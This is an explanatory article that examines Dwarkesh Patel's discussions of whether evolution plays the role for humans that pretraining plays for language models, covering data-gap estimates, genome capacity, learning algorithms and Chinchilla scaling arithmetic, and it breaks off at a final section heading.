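# Dwarkesh Patel on whether evolution was humanity's pretraining

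## What is the comparison between evolution and pretraining meant to explain?

The comparison between evolution and pretraining is meant to explain why people learn from so much less data than large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A child becomes a fluent speaker after hearing tens of millions of words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions. On this view, the child's word count leaves out most of the human's training, because evolution had been shaping brains for hundreds of millions of years before the child heard anything. A model starts from nothing and has to make up for that during pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training.

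Dwarkesh Patel is a podcaster and essayist who does long interviews with AI researchers and has asked several of them about the comparison. In *Human evolution and AI evolution*, an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, Greenberg (2024) interviewed Patel about how the development of AI does and does not resemble that of humans.

### Weights, priors and sample efficiency

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion of them. At the start of training, the weights are random and the model produces gibberish.

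*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a paper on openly licensed training text, defines pretraining as the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token, meaning a word or part of a word, in a body of text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. A loss function measures the error that training tries to reduce, and the loss is high when the model assigned little probability to the token that came next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. After trillions of such predictions, the weights hold a good deal of grammar, fact and reasoning technique, and later stages of training build on them.

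A prior is what a learner brings to a task before seeing any data from it. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The two are easy to confuse. A Spanish speaker needs fewer lessons to learn Italian than someone who speaks only Japanese, and anyone who counted only the lessons might credit the Spanish speaker with a gift for languages. The dispute over evolution and pretraining is about whether people likewise learn from little data because they start with a strong prior, in their case one supplied by evolution.

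### How large the gap is

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel estimated that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. These figures imply 100,000 hours of exposure, or about 15 hours a day for 18 years, so the estimate assumes a steady flow of language through every waking hour. It also counts each word as one token, although models split many words into several, but correcting for this would barely change the gap between human and model data.

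For a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, Patel estimates tens to hundreds of trillions of training tokens, and he describes the difference from the human figure as "close to a million fold". That multiple is at the upper end of his estimate. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human figure, 100 trillion is 500,000 times, and a full million takes 200 trillion. DeepSeek pretrained the larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, which makes the ratio 165,000. The research group Epoch AI likewise puts the largest datasets at tens of trillions of words. But it also estimates that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year, so a closed model could plausibly have used hundreds of trillions of tokens.

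Specialists in child language give lower estimates than Patel of how many words a person encounters. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition to train language models on roughly as much language as a child encounters. It uses an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. At the same rate, the total by 18 would be at most 126 million. With a human total of 100 million words, the DeepSeek ratio doubles to 330,000. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) compares 10 to 100 million words in early development with the 1 to 10 trillion that are common for models, which gives a ratio between 10,000 and a million.

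Comparing how much data people and models learn from shows their relative sample efficiency only if they end up equally skilled, and they don't. One reader who replied to Patel pointed out that people would do much worse than models at predicting the next token, which is what pretraining measures. Models also learn more languages and more facts than any person. The gap in sample efficiency also varies with the skill. The best BabyLM entries learned from no more than 100 million words, yet they beat Llama 2, which Meta trained on trillions, on the competition's tests, which lean towards grammar and language understanding.

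Experiments by Feng and colleagues hint at what models learn from the rest of the data. They trained small models on transcripts of everyday speech from the homes of 20 English-speaking families, about 2.8 million tokens in all. The best model preferred the grammatical sentence to the ungrammatical one in 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. All the models scored at chance on basic knowledge of the world. The transcripts amount to roughly a year of a child's input at most, far too little to settle what a whole childhood of text could teach a model. Still, the results fit the idea that trillions of tokens add more to a model's knowledge of the world than to its grammar.

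The gap extends beyond language. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times more data for their self-driving cars, even counting the teenager's 16 years of experience of the physical world.

### What the senses add

One objection to the 200 million figure is that it ignores everything children see, hear and touch. Patel accepts that the senses would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would greatly shrink the gap. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are 3,300 times a human total of 10 billion, but only 110 times a total of 300 billion. However, some models' totals include sensory data too. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*, the 2026 model Inkling trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video.

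The number of tokens in a childhood of vision depends on how finely one divides a scene, so someone could defend a much larger human total. Patel's reply, which does not depend on the count, is that blind people and deaf people miss a large part of the sensory stream but have the same general intelligence as everyone else, apart from tasks that require the missing sense. If billions of visual tokens made human learning so efficient, people born blind should be much slower learners in general. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language, and that this is evidently enough.

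The reply works best for vision, which supplies most of the sensory data. It doesn't show that a person could do without the senses altogether, because a blind child still hears, touches and moves about, and a deaf child still sees. The remark about deaf people's language is weaker, because Patel offers no count to support it and a signed conversation is as much language as a spoken one. But the example of blind people alone makes it hard to attribute most of human sample efficiency to the volume of sensory data.

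### The argument step by step

That leaves what people have at birth. The argument from evolution runs as follows:

1. A language model needs far more data than a human lifetime supplies.
2. A person starts life with an evolved brain, and a model starts with random weights.
3. A fair count of what each learner needed therefore adds evolution's search to the human side.
4. So the gap between a lifetime and a training run does not show that models learn badly.

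Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a careful version of the comparison in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei granted that the difference in sample efficiency is real and called it a puzzle, though one that probably doesn't matter. He offered a partial answer. The human brain, he said, begins with regions already connected to its inputs and outputs, while models "literally start as random weights". He suggested that pretraining falls somewhere between evolution and the learning a person does in life. In-context learning, in which a model adapts to its current input without changing its weights, would then fall between long-term and short-term human learning.

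The claim about starting points is right, since a model's weights are random before training and a newborn's brain is not. But the model also gets some of the benefit of evolution, because engineers chose its architecture and training method, and people with evolved brains wrote the text it learns from.

The main difficulty is defining a fair count of what humans and models learn from. Natural selection works through which animals survive and reproduce, not by processing tokens, and what it accumulates reaches a child mainly through a genome of about three gigabytes. Generations of ancestors can't be converted into a number of words, so "adding" evolution to the human side has to mean that whatever evolution built into the newborn brain does the job that pretraining does for a model. If so, comparing a human lifetime with a pretraining run leaves out the human equivalent of pretraining, just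 as counting only a Spanish speaker's Italian lessons leaves out the Spanish that made Italian easier to learn.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would only remove one reason to think that models learn badly, without giving any reason to think they learn well. But the comparison can be tested, because if pretraining plays the part of evolution, a pretrained model should need about as little data as a person does to learn the next thing. Amodei believes that models come close to this within a long input of about a million tokens, where they are "very good at learning and adapting".

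### Knowledge, or a way of learning

Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* covered two quite different answers to the question of what evolution built into the brain. Karpathy is an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years.

One answer is that evolution supplied knowledge. Karpathy's example was the zebra, which runs around and follows its mother within minutes of being born. Running is a complicated skill, and the foal has had no time to learn it by trial and error, so nearly all of it must be in place at birth. In language model terms, the zebra is born with trained weights. Karpathy inferred that DNA must encode these weights, but said he had no idea how.

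The other answer is that evolution supplied a way of learning. Patel, who leans towards this view, told Karpathy that evolution gives us "the algorithm to find the knowledge" and not really the knowledge itself. Pretraining a language model uses a single simple loss function, which scores its guesses about the next token. The neuroscience researcher Adam Marblestone suggested to Patel that evolution may have given the brain many loss functions, each for a different area and each switching on at its own stage of development, together forming a curriculum. A child with such a brain could be born knowing very little and still learn far more from each hour of experience than a model does from the equivalent text.

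Machine learning has its own version of this in meta-learning, which produces a better way of learning rather than a particular piece of knowledge. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) compares ordinary neural networks with networks that have been through a long outer loop of training meant to make them good at an inner loop of learning. The outer loop corresponds to evolution and the inner loop to a lifetime. The meta-trained networks were sample-efficient and the ordinary ones were not, so a long and wasteful search can produce an efficient learner. However, the meta-trained networks were good only within one domain, whereas people learn quickly across many.

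In his interview with Patel, Karpathy said that pretraining both gives a model knowledge and forms the internal circuits that make in-context learning possible. He called it "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point for other kinds of training.

What the argument can prove depends on which of the two answers is right. If evolution supplied knowledge, people are born with most of what they know and a lifetime of data only adds to it, so the data gap between people and models reveals little about how well either learns. If evolution supplied a way of learning, people do get more out of each word than models do in pretraining. Evolution would explain where that better method came from, but models would still lack it unless pretraining gives them a comparable one.

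## Did Patel argue that evolution was humanity's pretraining?

Patel mostly did not argue that evolution was humanity's pretraining. Between 2023 and 2026 he usually raised the comparison as a question for a guest or as a view other people held, and in June 2026 he argued against it himself. He wrote out a strong version of the argument in 2023, but gave it to a character he had invented for a debate. He came closest to agreeing in October 2025, when he told Karpathy that pretraining prepares a model to learn, somewhat as evolution prepares a person.

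### 2023: a question and an invented character

In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, an August 2023 interview, Patel asked Amodei how far the skills of people and models would overlap, given that models train on internet data and people got their training from evolution. Patel gave internet text and evolution matching roles, but he was asking about the resulting skills, not how much data either learner needs. Amodei expected a large overlap, because people's writing covers so much of what they do. He thought models would miss some skills, such as moving around in the world, and gain others that people lack, such as fluency in Base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters.

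More than an hour later, Patel asked whether the models' poor sample efficiency was a reason to worry. Amodei called it "one of the remaining mysteries". He estimated that models were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the human brain, counting one parameter as one synapse (a junction between neurons), yet they trained on 1,000 to 10,000 times more data. He suggested sensory input as a possible explanation, since images might make up most of what enters a brain. He added that the mismatch was one reason he distrusted biological analogies. Neither mentioned evolution in this exchange, although by February 2026 Amodei was offering the evolved brain as part of the answer.

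Patel connected evolution with sample efficiency that December, in his essay *Will scaling work?*. The essay is a debate between two made-up characters, Believer and Skeptic, about whether training ever larger language models on ever more data will lead to AI that can automate most mental work. Patel gave his own opinion only in the conclusion.

Believer first turns to human evolution when Skeptic complains that scaling would need 100,000 times more data than seems to exist. Believer hopes to get more from synthetic data, which is training material that models generate themselves, and argues that something similar happened to our ancestors. Once they had language, genes and culture evolved together, and people got better at making sense of what others said, much as a model might improve by learning from the output of its own copies. This analogy compares evolution to a way of getting more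 data when human text runs out, which is a later stage than pretraining on that text. It doesn't explain why a child needs so little text.

In an appendix, Believer cites the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel on primate brains. The human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its mass, while larger-brained rodents have far fewer than their brain mass would suggest. Believer concludes that primates have an unusually scalable neural architecture and compares it to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which gains more from added size than older designs did. But engineers choose an architecture before pretraining begins, so in this comparison evolution corresponds to their design work and nothing corresponds to pretraining.

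A footnote does make the pretraining comparison. Believer concedes that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, saw far more data than a person does growing up and was still "far dumber than us". But Believer says this count leaves out the knowledge already in the human genome, "a tiny compressed distillation" trained by hundreds of millions of years of evolution on far more data than GPT-4 ever saw. In this strong form of the argument from evolution, the genome is a pretrained model that contains knowledge.

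Skeptic doesn't reply to the footnote, and Patel doesn't discuss it in the conclusion. His own forecast was a 70% chance that scaling, along with better algorithms and hardware, would produce artificial general intelligence by 2040, and a 30% chance that Skeptic was right. That forecast is closer to Believer's, but he based it mainly on believers in scaling having predicted recent progress better than the sceptics had, and he didn't cite evolution as a reason. Patel evidently knew the argument by the end of 2023, but nothing in the essay suggests that he had adopted it.

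### Autumn 2025: the opposite order

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, Patel defended language models against one of their best-known critics by comparing their training to human childhood. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and reward. He considers language models a dead end because they mimic what people say and don't learn from the consequences of what they do. Patel answered that children begin by imitating too. Early in life, he said, a person isn't very useful and is mostly finding out how the world works, which "seems like a training phase".

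Sutton disagreed. Infants wave their hands and see what happens, he said, and nobody gives them examples of the right movement. Patel then cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on Arctic seal hunting, arguing that no one could work out from scratch how to make the bait, find the seal and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders before it can improve on their methods. Sutton agreed about seal hunting but thought such imitation was a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with squirrels.

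Patel took the argument further in early October. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), he pointed out that nobody alive invented their language or legal system, and said that picking up this inheritance is more like imitation than like reinforcement learning from scratch. He added that people don't literally predict the next token when they learn from their culture. Still, he compared pretraining to cultural learning, and mentioned evolution only in his closing remarks.

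There Patel said that evolution "does meta-RL to make an RL agent", which can then imitate others when it chooses to. Meta-RL here means using trial and reward to produce a creature that itself learns from reward. He said language models go "the opposite way". Developers begin with pure imitation, in pretraining, and then apply reinforcement learning in the hope of getting a coherent agent with goals.

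If that order is right, pretraining corresponds to something the evolved agent does during its life, not to evolution. Patel didn't conclude that starting with pretraining doomed language models. He gave the example of AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go partly from records of human games and became better than any human player. Its successor AlphaZero learned without human games and was better still, but used much more computing power. Similarly, Patel expected that language models would probably reach general AI first, and that the systems they went on to build would look more like what Sutton wants.

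### The exchange with Karpathy

Later in October, Patel put Sutton's case to Karpathy: animals make sense of the world without anyone labelling it for them, so AI should be able to do the same. Karpathy replied that he was wary of analogies with animals because evolution equips them with so much before birth, and he gave a newborn zebra as an example. He said AI companies are building "ghosts or spirits", because their training imitates what people have put on the internet. When he calls pretraining "crappy evolution", he is making a modest claim, because he doesn't know how to rerun actual evolution.

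Patel took Karpathy to mean that evolution and pretraining both build something that can then understand the world, and he objected that they produce very different things. Pretraining produces a model's weights, which are in effect its brain. The sperm and the egg contain no brain, so one has to grow, and three gigabytes of DNA can't specify every synapse. He suggested that evolution seems closer to finding the algorithm that does the learning during life.

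Karpathy agreed and dropped his suggestion that DNA encodes the brain's weights. He now said that it encodes some learning algorithms, which do part of the learning later. He still thought that "some miraculous compression" was going on, and his zebra example requires it.

Patel then distinguished, on Sutton's behalf, between knowledge and the algorithm that finds it, adding that pretraining seems to supply the knowledge. But he also suggested that the comparison could be saved if pretraining teaches a model how to learn, since it too would then resemble a search for an algorithm. The version in Believer's footnote, in which evolution and pretraining both supply knowledge, still fails.

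Karpathy conceded that Patel was right to push back, and answered that pretraining supplies both knowledge and the circuits for in-context learning. His defence of the comparison rests on the circuits. He regards the knowledge as partly a handicap, because models rely on it and do badly on tasks unlike what is on the internet. He would like researchers to find ways to remove much of it and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving ability.

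Patel then drew a parallel of his own. Pretraining adjusts a model's weights in small steps, a method called gradient descent. He said that in-context learning is a product of that process but works in some other way, just as evolution shapes a person's capacity to learn while the learning during their lifetime happens by another process. This is the closest Patel came to comparing pretraining with evolution himself, and he compared them as two ways of producing a learner. He did not claim that evolution had put knowledge in the brain, or that it justified the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

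Karpathy doubted one part of the parallel. He said in-context learning might run a small gradient descent inside the network. He recalled research on networks that learned to fit a line to pairs of numbers in their input, in which researchers found internal workings that looked like gradient descent. If he is right, pretraining and in-context learning are more alike than Patel supposed, which would undermine the contrast he drew, though pretraining would still have produced in-context learning.

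Patel wondered why, in that case, only in-context learning feels like real intelligence, and suggested that the difference might be how much a model stores per token. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and the weights of its 70-billion-parameter version take up about 0.07 bits per training token. When the same model processes a token in its current input, its working memory grows by about 320 kilobytes, or 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage space, not how much the model has learned, but they do point to one way pretraining resembles evolution, which is that both compress an enormous history into a comparatively small store.

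### Sutskever's first answer

Patel asked for the human counterpart of pretraining most directly in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. They had been discussing two imaginary students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours, also does very well, and will probably have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, but even more so. Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever said only that such people have "it", then said he didn't think pretraining had a human analogue.

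Patel did not endorse the idea. He replied with two analogies for pretraining "that people have proposed" and asked why they might be wrong. One was the first 13 to 18 years of life, when a person produces little but comes to understand the world. The other was evolution, as a three-billion-year search that results in a single human life.

Sutskever saw some similarity between pretraining and both evolution and childhood, and said that pretraining "tries to play the role of both". But he said childhood differs in the amount of data. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of what a model has and knows much less, yet somehow knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes that models make.

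Sutskever's answer about evolution was "maybe", but he said evolution might have an edge. He remembered reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man still spoke well and solved small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever compared emotion to what reinforcement learning researchers call a value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the outcome is known. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows that something went wrong before the game ends. Sutskever thought evolution may have hardcoded something like this into people, and that it wasn't obvious a model could get it from pretraining. When Patel asked whether it might come implicitly, Sutskever said it could.

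A single half-remembered patient is weak evidence. The case suggests that good decisions depend on emotion, but an injury to an adult brain can't show how much of the man's emotional guidance was inborn rather than learned. Still, Sutskever had proposed that evolution could supply a built-in sense of what is going well, in addition to knowledge or a learning algorithm. Later in the interview he gave a separate reason to doubt that evolution explains human learning, based on skills too recent to have evolved.

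### From question to objection

In December 2025, Patel opened the interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* by saying that he had been trying to find out "through all these interviews" how the brain does so much more with so much less data. Marblestone made his suggestion about the brain's loss functions in that interview.

In his June 2026 essay on AI's dependence on data, Patel lists "common objections" to comparing human and model sample efficiency, the first of which is that evolution is our pretraining. He rejects it because the genome is too small to hold a pretrained model and because even pretrained models need huge amounts of data for each further skill. In 2023, Believer had cited the genome's small size as a sign of how well evolution had compressed its lessons, but Patel now uses it as evidence that the genome can't contain them all.

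He suggested instead that evolution probably found the right loss functions, an idea he credited to Marblestone, and the right hyperparameters, the settings that engineers fix before training starts. He wrote that the equivalent of training the weights still happens within a lifetime, as the brain builds up its connections. He had told Sutton something similar nine months earlier, when he described childhood as a training phase. On this view, growing up, rather than evolution, is the human counterpart of pretraining.

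## Does evolution explain why people need so little data?

Evolution probably explains much of why people need less data than models, but by giving people a better way of learning rather than by storing in the genome what a model gets from pretraining. Patel's objections are strong against the idea of stored knowledge but much weaker against the idea of an evolved way of learning.

### How much the genome can hold

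Patel objects that the genome is too small to hold a pretrained model. He puts its size at 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins. That size is too high because it allows a whole byte, or eight bits, for each of the genome's three billion bases. DNA has only four kinds of base, so two bits are enough to identify one, and the genome comes to 0.75 gigabytes. The protein-coding part is 7.5 to 15 megabytes. Some of the rest controls when and where genes are active, so the amount that matters for building a brain lies somewhere between the protein-coding part and the whole genome.

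The correction makes Patel's case stronger. He estimates that frontier models have roughly five trillion parameters. At two bytes each, these parameters take up 10 terabytes, about 13,000 times the capacity of the genome. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and storing the strength of each at the same precision would take 200 terabytes.

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador did a similar calculation for the brain's wiring. It takes about 37 bits to specify which of 100 billion neurons a synapse connects to. A full list of 100 trillion connections therefore needs 3.7 quadrillion bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. But the worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and its genome has room to list them all.

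The human genome can't list the brain's connections one by one, but it can contain rules for making them. For example, a single rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours specifies a grid of any size. Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck". He concludes that most animal behaviour is inborn and that the genome encodes it as wiring rules, which fits poorly with Patel's conclusion. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and deer mice reared by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own. Zador suggested that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name as "supervised learning" for training neural networks on labelled examples, because that training has to achieve what both evolution and lifetime learning do for animals. He also noted that humans are an outlier and spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal.

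In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a neural network's skill survives compression into a much smaller "genome". They alternated between training a large network to recognise handwritten digits and training a much smaller one, the genome, to generate the large network's weights from labels identifying each pair of neurons. A genome of 1,973 parameters produced a network of 636,010 parameters that read 94% of digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with 98% for a fully trained network. For one video game, nearly all the skill survived compression by a factor of about 3,500.

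These results weaken the simplest form of Patel's objection, because a network's size on disk can greatly overstate how much information its skill requires. But reading digits is a small task with a lot of regular structure. A frontier model's weights also hold a huge number of names, dates and other facts that can't be derived from a rule, and most of them didn't exist while the human genome was evolving.

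The experiments also separated inborn skill from faster learning, which people tend to conflate when they talk about evolution. On a set of colour photographs, networks grown from a compressed genome began far ahead of random ones but then improved along the same curve, so they did not learn any faster. Shuvaev and colleagues had selected their genomes for skill at birth, so this doesn't rule out a genome that encodes faster learning, but inborn skill alone may not make a good learner.

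### Loss functions instead of weights

A learning algorithm takes up much less room than what it learns. In his December 2025 interview with Patel, Marblestone gave the example that the code for an eight-layer transformer is hardly longer than the code for a three-layer one. The loss and reward functions that he thinks evolution gave the brain are also compact. Patel saw that this would explain how such a small genome can build an intelligent brain. He said a reward function can be a single line of Python, so a thousand of them wouldn't take much space. At 80 characters a line, they would fill 80 kilobytes, about 1% of the protein-coding DNA alone.

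The difficulty is explaining how these functions can respond to things that did not exist when they evolved. People feel shame at offending an eminent scientist, for example, though there were no scientists when shame evolved. Marblestone borrows a solution from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and former physicist. Byrnes divides the brain into a Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem and holds the innate reactions, and a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex. The Steering Subsystem has crude senses of its own and might trigger a flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards the body. Part of the Learning Subsystem then learns to predict the flinch. This predictor can use everything the cortex has learned, including the word "spider", so eventually hearing that there is a spider on your back is enough to trigger the reaction. On this account,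 only the flinch and the predictor had to evolve.

Marblestone's evidence comes from atlases of cell types, especially in the mouse brain. The steering regions contain many more kinds of cell than the cortex, which has a fairly repetitive structure. If an innate circuit needs its own cell types to wire itself correctly, one would expect most of the genome's information to go toward building the steering regions. Marblestone admits, though, that no one knows how these cells connect or exactly what they do. The atlases fit his theory about where the innate machinery is, but they can't show that it makes learning thousands of times more efficient.

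*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers some evidence from machine learning, though it attributes most of the gap to unfair comparisons. Reinforcement learning long failed at games with rare rewards, because a program could play for hours without scoring. Agent57, a program with an added reward for novelty, beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a set of Atari titles. The post also describes work by Lee and colleagues, who trained a language model on 160 million tokens from cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple local rules. The model had to infer each grid's rule from context. It then learned from ordinary data 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than a model that started from random weights. A little abstract structure can evidently improve later learning, but a factor of 1.6 is far smaller than the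 human advantage.

### Skills too recent to have evolved

In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever suggested that evolution explains people's ability to learn from little data better for old skills than for recent ones. He thinks there is a strong case that evolution gave people a lot for vision, hearing and movement, which our ancestors needed for many millions of years. He remembers being excited about cars at five and is fairly sure he could already recognise them well enough to drive, although a five-year-old spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. Mathematics and programming are too recent for that explanation. If people learn quickly and reliably in a domain that barely existed until recently, he said, this suggests that they "might have just better machine learning, period".

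The best reply to Sutskever is that the ability to learn evolved too. His argument makes inborn knowledge of mathematics very unlikely, but a general method of learning could have evolved for other reasons and turned out to work for algebra. One such reason, which Patel and Marblestone discussed, is that a bigger cortex became more valuable once people could learn from an elder how to make a spear. Growing one may have taken relatively few genetic changes, since it mostly meant making more of what a mouse already has. On this reading, Sutskever has shown that evolution supplied a general way of learning rather than mathematical knowledge, but not that evolution had little to do with why people need so little data.

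His argument also assumes that a new skill can't draw on old knowledge, but experiments with video games suggest it can. Dubey and colleagues (2018), whose work the LessWrong post describes, asked people to play a simple platform game, then hid cues that players normally rely on, for example by replacing meaningful objects with plain blocks or disguising which surfaces could bear weight. When the researchers masked the main object cues together, the time people took to finish rose from under two minutes to over 20. Most of these changes barely affected a reinforcement learning program, because it had never used the cues. A commenter on the post cited work in which researchers hand-coded general assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals into a program, which then learned Atari-style games almost as efficiently as people do.

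Video games are as recent as programming, so prior knowledge can do a lot to speed up learning even in a new domain. But these experiments can't separate inborn knowledge, which may include part of our sense that things fall, from knowledge picked up in childhood, such as that keys open doors.

In crescit_eundo's Hacker News thread *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), the commenter orbital-decay argued that people learn new mathematics by building on what they already know, which took generations to work out, and that a caveman with the same biology would look much less impressive. This leaves less for evolution to explain. But models get the same mathematics from their training text, so culture explains little of why people need fewer examples than models do.

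### Data for each new skill

Another of Patel's objections doesn't depend on his being right about the genome. Even if pretraining only brings a model to the point where evolution leaves a person, the model should then learn a new skill from about as little data as a person does, and Patel says it doesn't. He writes that an educated person doesn't need 100 different professors to learn a new programming language. But AI companies hire specialists to convert old documents into polished Word files or to write realistic securities filings, and he estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. During reinforcement learning, a model may also make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem that a student would try once or twice.

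The 100 professors are an illustration rather than a measurement, and the amount of data companies buy is a poor guide to how little data a model needs. As Patel points out, companies can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions, so extra data may be worth buying even for a small gain in reliability. Inborn knowledge might explain his robot example. People can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours, while robots trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended tasks. But Sutskever thinks movement is one of the areas where evolution gave people the most.

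The commenter orbital-decay argues that Patel should instead compare an educated person learning something new with in-context learning, which can work from a few examples or even one. It "teaches new programming languages to the model just fine", the commenter wrote, although it is limited by attention and gets worse as the input grows long. The LessWrong post makes the same case, arguing that a frontier model can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once.

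This reply seems right for programming languages, and Patel chose a bad example. A model that has seen a vast amount of code needs little more than the manual for a new language, much like an experienced programmer. The reply is weaker for work that manuals describe poorly, such as judging which problems in a company's accounts should stop a merger. In-context learning is limited by the knowledge it builds on, and the market for expert data suggests that this knowledge isn't yet good enough for many professional tasks.

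Driving became the main test case in the debate under the LessWrong post. Its author argued that 30 hours understates how long people take to learn to drive, because those hours come after roughly two decades of pretraining. Byrnes agreed that counting only the lessons is unfair. He proposed instead giving a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. Byrnes said no existing algorithm would then drive like a person, because if one could, somebody would have used it instead of doing the far harder work that Waymo and Tesla did.

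The author answered that the obstacle may be partly hardware. The computer in a current Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion heavily compressed parameters. The brain has thousands of times as many synapses. The author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing program, EfficientZero V2, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years is far more than 30 hours, but less than a teenager's waking life. The author conceded, though, that some algorithmic ideas are still missing, which is most of what Byrnes claimed.

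EfficientZero V2 is sample-efficient because it learns a model of its environment and plans inside it. After about two hours of play per game, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games. Byrnes doubts that such results show machines catching up with people, because he counts imagined experience as practice. He gave the example of AlphaZero, which trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if all but 100 of them had taken place "in its head", he would still want to know about the 40 million. People lost in thought also take in little from their senses, so human imagination uses up hours that could have supplied new data. The author thinks methods like this mostly achieve sample efficiency through extra computation. If so, engineers could narrow the gap by using more computation, without discovering how the brain does it.

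### Would a bigger model need less data?

Patel argues that brain size doesn't fully explain why people need so little data, because even unlimited parameters would reduce a model's data needs only about tenfold. Larger models do learn more from each token, and if one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is larger than any current model, by a factor of 20 by his figures.

It rests on *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula to the results of more than 400 training runs. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model in the paper:

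$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The middle term is the added loss from having too few parameters, and the last is the added loss from having too little data.

Training takes computing power roughly proportional to N times D. In a compute-optimal model, moving a little of the budget from data to parameters, or back, no longer lowers the loss. Setting the two effects equal gives

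$$\alpha\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}=\beta\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

so the parameter penalty is β/α times the data penalty. Now let N grow without limit. The parameter penalty vanishes, and the data penalty can rise by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss returns to where it was. Because that penalty shrinks only as D to the power β, the amount of data can fall by a factor of

$$\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

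With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the factor is 8.5. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original fit had stopped too early and re-estimated the exponents as 0.3478 and 0.3658, which gives 7.1. Patel's "factor of ~10" is therefore slightly high. A model with 20 times more parameters, which is the brain's size by his figures, would reduce the data needed only four- to fivefold.

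Patel adds that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result, and he is right for any plausible constants. If the two exponents are equal, the factor is 2 to the power 1/β, so a thousandfold saving would require β to be about 0.1, roughly a third of the measured values.

The formula is questionable because it treats the two penalties as independent. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi et al., 2026) found that its errors are largest when model size and data are badly out of balance, and a model with unlimited parameters is the extreme case. The paper corrects this by raising the sum of the two penalties to a power. That changes the loss but not which combinations of N and D give equal loss, so the derivation still works, and the paper's exponents give savings of 2.6- to 8.6-fold.

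Patel's answer also assumes a compute-optimal model, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often far exceed that ratio to get a small model that is cheap to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Such a model has a larger parameter penalty to remove. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla formula gives a 15-fold saving with the original constants and a 33-fold saving with the re-estimated ones. Both savings are still small compared with a gap of 10,000-fold or more.

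All this is extrapolation, since the largest models in the Chinchilla data had about 16 billion parameters. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse the further they go beyond the runs used to fit it. But the formula would have to be very wrong for size alone to explain human learning.

Patel concludes that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether". That counts against size as an explanation but not against evolution. The Chinchilla law describes networks that start from random weights and learn by predicting text, and a brain does neither. Evolution could have given people a better starting point and a better learning method, either of which could put them on a different curve.

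### An explanation that leaves the gap open

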